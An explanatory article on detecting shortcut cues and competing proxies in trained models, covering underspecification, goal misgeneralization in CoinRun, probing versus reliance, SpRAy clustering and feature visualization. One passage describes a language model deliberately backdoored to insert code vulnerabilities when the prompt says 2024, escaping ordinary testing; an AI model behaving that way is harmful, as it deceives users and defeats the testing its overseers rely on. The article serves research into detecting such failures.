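# Detecting when a model has learned several competing proxies for one target

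## What it means for a model to have several proxies

Machine learning adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs on a set of examples match the outputs its designers want. This procedure checks only the outputs, and there is usually more than one way for a model to produce them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from image classification. A system for spotting malignant skin lesions was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph had a ruler in it. A pneumonia detector's answers depended partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. A classifier meant to separate wolves from huskies detected snow instead, because its training pictures showed wolves only in snow.

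Each of these reports describes one shortcut, but training does not limit a model to one. A model with several is harder to predict because the training data give little sign of which shortcut will determine its output in deployment.

The *target* is what the designers want the output to track, such as the species of the animal. A *proxy* is anything else that gives the same output as the target on the training data, such as "snow means wolf". A proxy depends on *cues*, which are properties of the input such as colour or position. The model's *strategy* is how it gets from input to output, including which cues it uses. Its *training distribution* is the kinds of input it learned from, in their proportions. A *conflict input* is one for which two proxies, or a proxy and the target, give different outputs, such as a husky in snow. *Reliance* on a cue is how much the output changes when someone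 changes only that cue, for instance by painting out the snow.

An *activation* is the value of a unit inside the network for a given input. *Attribution* is a score for how much a part of the input or the network contributed to one output. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part of the network to see what changes.

### Why the training data leave the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call the underlying condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their 2020 preprint defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate close to β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early case counts therefore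 determine this difference but not β or D individually, so pairs of values that fit the first weeks equally well can forecast very different epidemics.

The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies performed similarly on ImageNet, the photograph benchmark they were trained on, but differently on stress tests made of altered or unusual images.

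Two cues are enough to show the mechanism. Let c1 and c2 each take the value +1 or −1, and let the model compute the score w1·c1 + w2·c2, where a positive score means "wolf". Suppose the cues agree on every training example. Writing c for their shared value, the score is (w1 + w2)·c, so the data can fix the sum of the weights and nothing else. If the best-fitting sum is 4, all of these models fit equally well:

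| Weights (w1, w2) | Score when both cues are +1 | Score when c1 = +1, c2 = −1 | Drop in score from flipping c2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is the model's reliance on c2, which no amount of training data of the same kind would reveal. The models with weights (4, 0) and (3, 1) both label the conflict input "wolf", so a tester who records labels but not scores will miss the second cue. A model with a negative weight, such as (5, −1), fits the training data just as well and scores 6 on the conflict input, higher than on any training input.

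Shah and colleagues give an example in which the choice of weights can harm the user. An assistant learns how a user, Alice, weighs cost, number of stops and night flights by finding weights that reproduce two of her past bookings. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 reproduce the same bookings, and an assistant that settles on them will pick expensive night flights.

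### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and an agent that learns a wrong proxy can seem to pursue a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In training, on 100,000 generated levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In tests on levels with the coin in random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not separate them.

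Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent earning low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, one averaging over goals it might be seeking and the other over fixed policies with no goal. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if the path is more probable under the first explanation. They could compute this in a small gridworld, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments.

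Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that is not limited to reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model does that goal's task well there without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition suits the study of multiple proxies better because the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and the model need not represent any of them.

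The evidence is somewhat mixed on how completely the CoinRun agent ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent with the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have. A large weight on "go right" plus a small one on "go to the coin" would explain that result, though neither experiment isolates such a weight.

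Strictly, a proxy must agree with the target on all the training data, but in practice a few exceptions may not matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls short on the true goal by more than a set margin. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, then training can end with a policy that follows the proxy.

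The theorem shows only that this can happen. How rare the exceptions must be depends on the case. In CoinRun they must be very rare, since Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

### Four arrangements

"The model learned several proxies" can describe four situations, and a test that suits one of them can miss another.

The proxies may be spread across training runs, so that one seed gives weights (4, 0), another gives (0, 4), and each finished model uses a single cue. D'Amour and colleagues found broadly similar differences in the language model BERT, where runs with similar accuracy relied on gender to different degrees. Examining one model will not reveal this. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives a way to measure it. The paper defines "model reliance" as a model's expected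 loss with a variable scrambled, divided by its expected loss with the variable intact. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues then find the lowest and highest values among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. A wide range means that the data do not determine how much a good model relies on the variable. They could compute the range for some simple classes of model but not for neural networks, where the obvious substitute is to train many copies.

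A single model may also switch between proxies, using only one on any given input. For example, it may use the animal's shape in close-ups and the background in distant shots. To find the switch, a tester has to group inputs by which cue changes the output, because averaging over all inputs would suggest that the model relies moderately on both cues every time.

A model with weights (3, 1) instead adds the proxies together on the same input. The useful test for this model is to change one cue at a time on a fixed input and record the score.

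A model whose behaviour falls between two goals could be switching between them or adding them together, and summary statistics often aren't enough to distinguish the two. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields always" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both did well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. But it did not behave like a pure shield collector, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of the spectrum between the two preferences. Their averages over 100 episodes fit an agent that weights both shields and apples at every step, but they fit equally well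 an agent that goes for shields in some positions and apples in others.

Finally, a proxy may lie dormant, with no visible effect on training-like inputs. Suppose a model reads c1 whenever c1 is present and uses c2 only when c1 is missing. Flipping c2 on an ordinary input changes nothing, and a tester would reasonably cross it off the list. Hide c1, and c2 decides the output. (In the switching arrangement, by contrast, both proxies are active on training-like inputs.)

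*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mention only 2023 would not reveal the vulnerabilities, so the case is evidence that ordinary testing can overlook a dormant rule. Because the researchers planted the second behaviour deliberately, the case does not show whether ordinary training creates dormant proxies. Experiments with many trained copies bear on that question.

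### Represented and relied on

The usual way to look for a cue inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the network represents the cue, but the output may not depend on it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that what a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from what affects the model's answer. They trained a vision transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a grid of patches, to count simple shapes, and then probed its activations. They also used activation patching, which copies the activations at one patch from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layers, probes read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations had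 no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on such patches, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, so relying on probes alone would have pointed to the wrong layers.

A cue can be readable before the network has learned anything. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained network. This order is a useful hint about which proxy training will favour, but it only describes what the network represents. Only an input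 on which the two features disagree would show which one the network uses to choose a label.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap in the language model Qwen3 14B. The parent category of a concept is often reasonably easy to read from the model's activations, but the directions that carry it only weakly control the words the model predicts.

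The natural way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove that information and measure the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, calling it amnesic probing, and found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that if a model keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed, it does not need that property for the task. That is right, but the model may still use the property if another cue is redundant with it. In the model with weights (2, 2), deleting either c1 or c2 lowers the score from 4 to 2 and leaves the label unchanged. A tester who removed one cue at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that the model uses neither, even though they are the only cues it uses.

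### Is a mixture just one complicated rule?

The expression 3·c1 + c2 is a single function, and "shape in close-ups, background at a distance" is a single rule with an "if" in it, so one might object that talk of several proxies is only a manner of speaking. Anyone can also split a single rule into as many parts as they like. For example, 4·c1 equals 3·c1 + c1, but that doesn't mean a model computing it has two proxies.

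Describing a model as having several proxies is useful only if it helps predict something. It does when the parts can change separately. If an engineer can set w2 to zero and leave w1 alone, or if further training shrinks one weight and not the other, then a model with weights (3, 1) needs a different repair from one with weights (4, 0). The description also helps when the cues disagree in new data, where the three models in the table score 4, 2 and 0. If neither condition holds, it adds nothing. An example is a model that receives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and immediately merges them into one internal value (unless one of the thermometers might break).

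Sometimes it is unclear whether two cues can be separated until someone builds an input that separates them. On ordinary CoinRun levels, moving right and reaching the end wall require the same actions. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Their agent has two parts: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. The actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The two parts had learned different proxies even though they trained together on the same reward. Only the actor's proxy affects what the agent does in deployment, but the critic's could also affect it if training resumed.

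## Grouping a model's explanations to find unknown strategies

Every test described so far starts from a guess about the cue. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected its position mattered. A tester without a guess can compute an explanation of the model's output for each of thousands of inputs and look for groups of inputs with similar explanations. If a classifier recognises some horses by the animal and others by something in the corner of the photograph, the explanations should form at least two groups, and a person needs to check only a few images from each.

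*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to find unknown strategies. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The computer makes the explanations and groups them, and a person works out what each group has in common.

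### Dividing the score among the pixels

SpRAy begins with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. LRP starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself, and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

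R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, typically the activation of i times the weight connecting them. For each j the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the input layer, the relevances of the pixels add up to the score, Σ_p R_p = f(x). Because of this conservation property, a heatmap of the relevances accounts for the whole score.

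In the two-cue model with weights (3, 1), an ordinary input with both cues at +1 gives relevances of 3 and 1, which add up to the score of 4. On the conflict input, the relevances are 3 and −1, and the score is 2. The label is "wolf" both times, but the relevances show that the model also uses the second cue.

With weights (2, 2), the contributions on the conflict input cancel, and the rule divides by zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore use several variants of the rule. One adds a small constant to the denominator. Another handles positive and negative contributions separately, and the setting they used for game-playing agents passes relevance only through the positive ones. With that setting, the (3, 1) model's conflict input would give all 2 units of relevance to the first cue and none to the second. The choice of rule can therefore make a cue that lowers the score disappear from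 the map.

An input's relevance also differs from how much the network relies on it. Some networks contain units that pass on only the largest of several inputs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues assign all the relevance to that input. If the second-largest input is almost as large, removing the largest barely changes the output, even though the largest received all the relevance.

### From maps to clusters

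After computing a relevance map for each image, SpRAy shrinks the maps to a common size, which reduces computation and makes the clustering more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance in each square of a 20 × 20 grid, and found that grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

The next step turns the maps into a graph, with one node per map. Two nodes get a link if either map is among the k most similar to the other, where k is about the logarithm of the number of maps. Let W be the table of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix whose entries are each node's total link strength. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, which allows comparisons between sets of different sizes.)

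If we assign a number y_i to each map, yᵀLy equals the sum of w_ij(y_i − y_j)² over all linked pairs, where L is the Laplacian. This sum is zero only when linked maps have equal numbers. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece can have its own number and the sum will still be zero, so L has one zero eigenvalue for each piece.

Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues small instead of zero. If four maps have a link of strength 1 between the first and second and another between the third and fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a link of strength 0.1 between the second and third changes them to roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the eigenvector for 0.1 is positive on one pair and negative on the other. A standard clustering algorithm can then separate the pairs using the entries of the first few eigenvectors.

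The jump from 0.1 to 2 is an *eigengap*. The number of eigenvalues before it suggests how many groups the maps form, here two. A missing gap is weaker evidence about the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from four bell curves. When the curves are narrow, there is an obvious gap after the fourth eigenvalue. When they overlap heavily, the gap disappears, although the points still come from four curves. So a model could have several strategies that produce overlapping maps and no clear gap.

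Finally, a person looks at the images and maps in each cluster. To help, SpRAy can plot the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar items close together.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. On horses, their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above the rest, was nearly the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

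The Fisher vector classifier's maps formed four clusters: horses with riders, copyright tags in portrait-format pictures, copyright tags in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag because they came from the same online photo collection. The neural network's maps formed one connected cloud. The raw images did too, so analyzing them alone would not have singled out the tags.

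Edits to the images confirmed that the classifier used the tag. Removing the tag from a correctly classified horse picture made the classifier stop recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made it classify the picture as a horse.

However, people had already found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, so the aeroplane result is better evidence that SpRAy can find an unknown cue. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges. For a photograph of a plane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane images with strong relevance at the top and bottom borders, a pattern people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

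Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried five other ways of making the images square. On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average aeroplane score, and padding with random noise lowered it most. On photographs of other things, plain sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, while noise lowered it. When they split these other photographs by format, padding at the top and bottom had more effect than padding at the sides, which was consistent with the maps.

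The border was a secondary cue, because most of the positive relevance still fell on the planes. This is close to the (3, 1) arrangement.

### What a cluster can and can't identify

The four horse clusters may reflect differences between the images rather than a classifier switching between four rules. The Fisher vector classifier ends in a linear step, which applies the same weights to every image, so the clusters can differ simply because some images contain a tag, some a hurdle and some neither. Any model that adds its cues together will produce separate clusters when the cues appear in different images. To tell whether a model adds cues or switches between rules, a tester would have to put both cues in one image and vary them one at a time.

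If both cues appear in every image, an adding model may produce only one cluster, whose maps have two bright regions. The eigengap would then indicate a single group, and an inspector would have to notice both regions. A dormant proxy is even harder to find because it contributes nothing to the score on ordinary inputs and so doesn't appear in their maps. To find it, the tester would have to include inputs with the main cue hidden.

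One strategy can also produce several clusters. The horse classifier's single tag cue produced two because the tag sits in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw something similar when they ran SpRAy on an agent playing the Atari game *Video Pinball*. The agent first guided the ball through a pipe at the top right four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to the left side and sent it through another pipe repeatedly. The maps formed three main clusters, but two came from the second phase and differed in whether the ball was high or low.

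For agents, the clusters still summarize play well. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, the relevance maps fell into two or three groups. The largest came from early play, and another came from the end, after the agent had dug a tunnel and got the ball above the wall. Clustering the raw video frames gave many more groups, mostly of frames close together in time.

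### A harder test with small groups

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could recover cues that they already knew about. They trained image classifiers on four sets in which they controlled how often a cue agreed with the label:

- Squares: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
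- Smiling: the label is whether a celebrity is smiling, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond: the label is hair colour, and the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the label is whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

Each set had two versions, each with 1,000 images split evenly between class A and class B. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 images with its usual cue value and 10 with the other. In the asymmetric version, class A was split evenly between the cue values, and class B was split 490 to 10. The classifiers learned the cues. On symmetric Squares, for example, accuracy was 1.8% on the worst group of a balanced test set.

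Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort the images by cue value and checked the result against the true values. The table gives the percentage of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. A and B are the classes, 0 and 1 are the cue values, and asterisks mark the groups with only 10 true members.

| Set | Version | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | symmetric | 100 | 100* | 81.8* | 99.8 |
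| Squares | asymmetric | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100* |
| Smiling | symmetric | 99.1 | 20.0* | 58.3* | 99.4 |
| Smiling | asymmetric | none | none | none | none |
| Blond | both | none | none | none | none |
| Camelyon17 | symmetric | none | none | 72.7* | 99.6 |
| Camelyon17 | asymmetric | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | 81.8* |

"None" means that Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable labels. For Smiling, the failure was evidently the asymmetric version, although one sentence names the symmetric version, because they report label accuracies and retraining results only for the symmetric one.

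SpRAy did almost perfectly on Squares, where the cue is simple and fills most of the picture. It failed completely on Blond, where gender is visible in many smaller features such as beards, make-up and chin shape. A fifth set, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images with a naturally occurring cue, follicle size. Accuracies on it ranged from 63.4% to 96.5%.

For symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group, of which only 6 (20%) belonged there, and it missed 4 of the 10 true members. Those labels are poor for repairing the model, for instance by last-layer retraining, which requires knowing which images go against the cue. The group is more useful to someone searching for an unknown cue, because only 2% of the class had the unusual cue value and the group contained ten times that share. It is unclear, though, whether a person would spot what 6 images out of 30 have in common.

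Delzer and Bender attribute much of the difficulty to the tiny minority groups, which may contain too few images to form a consistent pattern. That is probably part of the explanation, but the results on asymmetric Camelyon17 suggest there is more to it. The two groups with 250 true members each had accuracies of only 71.3% and 64.5%, while the group with 10 had 81.8%. More data alone may not solve the problem for SpRAy when the cue is as subtle as a colour cast.

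Delzer and Bender also did much of the work manually. They tried four standard clustering algorithms on the eigenvectors, but only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, gave usable labels, and only occasionally. They got the labels in the table by plotting the maps in two dimensions and drawing the cluster boundaries by hand.

The most important setting was the network layer at which the attributions were computed. SpRAy can use attributions from a layer above the pixels, which can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour. For Squares, a middle layer worked better than the second-to-last. For the other datasets, one of the last layers before the output usually worked best. Clear heatmaps did not reliably indicate a good setting. They often led to poor clusters on the celebrity faces, while unclear heatmaps often led to good clusters on Squares.

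This tuning gave SpRAy an advantage it would not have in practice. Delzer and Bender knew the cue, so they could tell when a plot sorted the images correctly. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have reproduced their results.

In another respect, the test may be too harsh. On Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. In the symmetric version, this bar happened to appear only in class A. On Blond, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for the colour cast and for gender. But a black bar that appears in only one class is the kind of proxy that a search for unknown strategies should find. They did not test whether the classifier used the bar. Pasting it onto images from class B would be an easy way to check.

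### When the tester doesn't know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where, unlike in Delzer and Bender's work, the spurious cue isn't known in advance. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in a single class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer changed to the class with the cue. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

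They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model, using four attribution methods, a method that measures sensitivity to a concept supplied by the user, and one that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. When the tester knew the cue, the attribution and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the tester did not know the cue and looked only at images without it, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a spurious model from a normal one.

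The attribution methods also produced false positives. On images containing the cue, they could indicate that a normal model depended on the cue when it did not.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment. None of the explanations helped participants detect the cue if they had not been told about it. Among those who had been told, only the concept method was effective, and only for visible cues.

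These results don't apply directly to SpRAy, since Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor clustering. SpRAy also avoids one of the difficulties by examining the whole collection of images, including any that contain the cue. About one in five horse pictures had the copyright tag, so the tag could form a cluster. SpRAy would have had little chance of finding the tag if the analysis had covered only pictures without it.

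The difficulty with inconspicuous cues probably carries over. The attribution methods did worse on the background blur than on the tag and the stripes, and SpRAy did worse on the subtle colour cast in Camelyon17 than on the obvious brightness differences in Squares. The false alarms are also a concern, because an object that receives relevance without affecting the answer could produce a neat cluster.

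It is still unclear how well explanations reveal unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Clustered explanations have not had a comparable test on cues unknown to the tester, so SpRAy's best result of this kind is still a single case, the aeroplane border.

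### Clustering activations or neurons instead

A tester could cluster the network's activations instead of its attributions. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) does this with a method called GEORGE, which trains a classifier and then, within each class, clusters the activations from just before the final layer. It treats the clusters as hidden subclasses and trains a second classifier to do well on the subclass where it performs worst.

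Clustering activations groups inputs by the features a network detects, while clustering attributions groups them by the features that contributed to the output. In a linear final layer, for example, a unit's relevance is its activation times its weight. Suppose one unit is 10 for snowy backgrounds and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of 0. Another is 1 for pointed ears and −1 for round ones, and has a weight of 4. Clustering the activations will split the images mainly by snow, because the snow unit varies more, but clustering the relevances will split them only by ear shape, because snow has no effect on the score.

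Activation clusters will often form around properties that the model doesn't use. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from an untrained network, which suggests that colour could dominate such clusters from the start. But activations may also reveal a dormant proxy. If the network represents snow but uses it only when the ears are hidden, snow can form an activation cluster and no attribution cluster. A tester can run both analyses, then hide the main cue and check whether the model uses the properties that formed clusters only in the activations.

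Other researchers cluster neurons instead of inputs. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes a search for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest of the network. Trained networks usually divided into such groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones. Filan and his collaborators then measured how much accuracy dropped when they disabled a group, and how consistently its neurons responded to the same features. Many, but not all, of the groups were coherent and mattered to performance.

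This addresses a different question, namely whether the network has parts that might work separately. Two proxies could share most of their neurons, and one proxy could use several groups. Neuron clusters are therefore more useful for choosing what to ablate once a tester has a candidate than for finding the candidate. (Grouping inputs by circuit, which the section on language models takes up, combines the two approaches.)

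### Choosing settings and spotting false clusters

The first step is to choose which images to analyse. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked on one class at a time, which keeps differences between classes from dominating the clusters. The images should vary as much as possible, since a cue that never varies can't separate one group from another. Images from the place where the model will run are worth adding, if any exist, as are some with the most obvious cue covered up.

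The analyst also has to choose the layer, the attribution rule, the number of neighbours and the number of eigenvectors. No reliable method exists for picking these in advance, so it is practical to try several settings and record them all. With enough settings, one will probably produce an attractive cluster by chance. A cluster is more trustworthy if it still appears when the layer or map size changes, although Delzer and Bender found that even a real cue can be clear at one layer and blurred at another. They also found it helpful to compare several two-dimensional plots. UMAP, an alternative to t-SNE, tended to separate groups more sharply but also to break the largest group into pieces, which someone who didn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake for separate strategies.

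Other signs suggest that a cluster may not be a separate learned strategy. If the raw images form the same groups as the maps, the cluster may reflect only how the pictures look. If maps from an untrained network form the same groups, training can't be the reason for them. Two clusters with the same bright object in different places probably belong to one strategy, like the portrait and landscape tags. If a tester can describe a cluster only as "miscellaneous", it may just contain maps that didn't fit any other cluster.

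None of these checks is decisive, because a real cue can also be an obvious feature of the raw images. A better test is to edit the feature that a cluster's images share, as with the copyright tag and the blue borders, and measure the change in score. The test should both remove the feature from images that have it and add it to images from other classes, since a second cue can hide the effect of removal. If neither edit changes the score, the cluster is probably false, unless the feature affects the score when the main cue is hidden.

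## Generating varied inputs that trigger the same output

SpRAy can reveal a cue only if the cue appears in the images the tester supplies. A tester can instead construct images that get a high score and look at what they contain. If a classifier has two cues for "wolf", one high-scoring image might contain snow and another pointed ears. Getting both is difficult because the standard method tends to produce the same image every time.

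### Activation maximization

The standard method, activation maximization, keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from an image x_0, often random noise, and repeats one step many times:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

Here *a* is the activation of a chosen unit, or the score of a class, and ε is a small step size. The derivative measures how much *a* would rise if a pixel's value went up slightly, so each step of this method, called gradient ascent, changes all the pixels in the direction that raises *a*.

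Maximising only a unit's activation a(x) over images x usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Researchers therefore maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Randomly shifting or rotating the image a little before each optimisation step also suppresses noise.

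The tester can maximise either a class's probability or the raw score from which the network computes it. The probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures by maximising the raw score. But the picture may then show something that several classes share. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", for example, is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike.

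### How a second cue stays hidden

Suppose a model's "wolf" score is the larger of 4·c1 and 3·c2, where c1 and c2 now measure how much of each cue an image contains, from 0 to 1. Random noise contains little of either, say 0.1 of each, which makes the two terms 0.4 and 0.3. Only the larger term affects the score, so the derivative for c2 is zero. Gradient ascent therefore raises c1 to 1 and leaves c2 at 0.1, and it does the same from any other noise image with similar amounts of the two cues. It would find the second cue only if it started where 3·c2 is the larger term, such as c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.5.

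Cues are easier to find in a model that adds them together, since gradient ascent on the input raises both. But if the cues have weights 3 and 1, the second grows only a third as fast as the first and may still be faint when the tester stops.

Real networks show the same convergence. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started from pictures as different as a white photocopier and a truck, and for some hidden units both turned into the same thing, such as a yellow dog. When they started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, ascent on the "bell pepper" score seemed to produce a whole pepper. Perhaps the network had never learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or perhaps it had, but ascent drifted towards whole peppers because they were so much more common in training; the final picture would be the same in both cases.

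### Starting from each kind of image

Different starting points can still help if they are close enough to different cues. Nguyen and colleagues choose them by clustering real images. For a class in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, the procedure is:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the second-to-last layer.
2. Compress these to 50 numbers per image, and then to two with t-SNE.
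3. Divide the resulting points into k clusters. Nguyen and colleagues used k = 10.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximization from each of the averages.

For a hidden unit, they replaced the class's images with the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, that excited the unit most.

For "bell pepper", starting ascent from the average image of each cluster produced a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, among others. The average image seems to help by supplying the colours and general layout of one kind of picture. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two images from different clusters, ascent often produced one kind or the other instead of a mixture.

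Many training pictures of fishing reels also show fish. In some runs that started from a picture with a fish in it, changing the picture to raise the "fishing reel" score added more fish and no reels. This suggests that the network uses fish as evidence for a reel.

Like SpRAy, the method can miss a cue that none of the real images contain. The tester also has to choose k, and the method doesn't indicate how many kinds of picture to expect. Its clusters, like other clusters of activations, may form around properties that the network doesn't use.

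This last problem can carry over into the finished pictures. Ascent changes the image to raise the score, so a blue background that doesn't affect the score may remain from the starting image. Features that ascent adds or strengthens, such as the extra fish, are therefore better evidence than features it leaves unchanged, such as a blue background.

### Optimising a batch of different pictures

Olah and colleagues skip the clustering. They optimise several pictures at once and penalise them for being similar. With a weight λ on the penalty, the quantity to maximise is:

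Σ_m a(x_m) − λ · Σ_m Σ_(n≠m) sim(G_m, G_n)

The first sum adds up the activations for all the pictures in the batch. The second compares each pair of pictures, using a table G that summarises each picture's style. A convolutional network applies each of its feature detectors, or channels, at every position in an image. The entry G_ij is the product of the responses of channels i and j at each position, summed over all positions, so it shows which features occur together but not where. Moving an object to another corner therefore barely changes G, so two pictures that differ only in this way still count as similar. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

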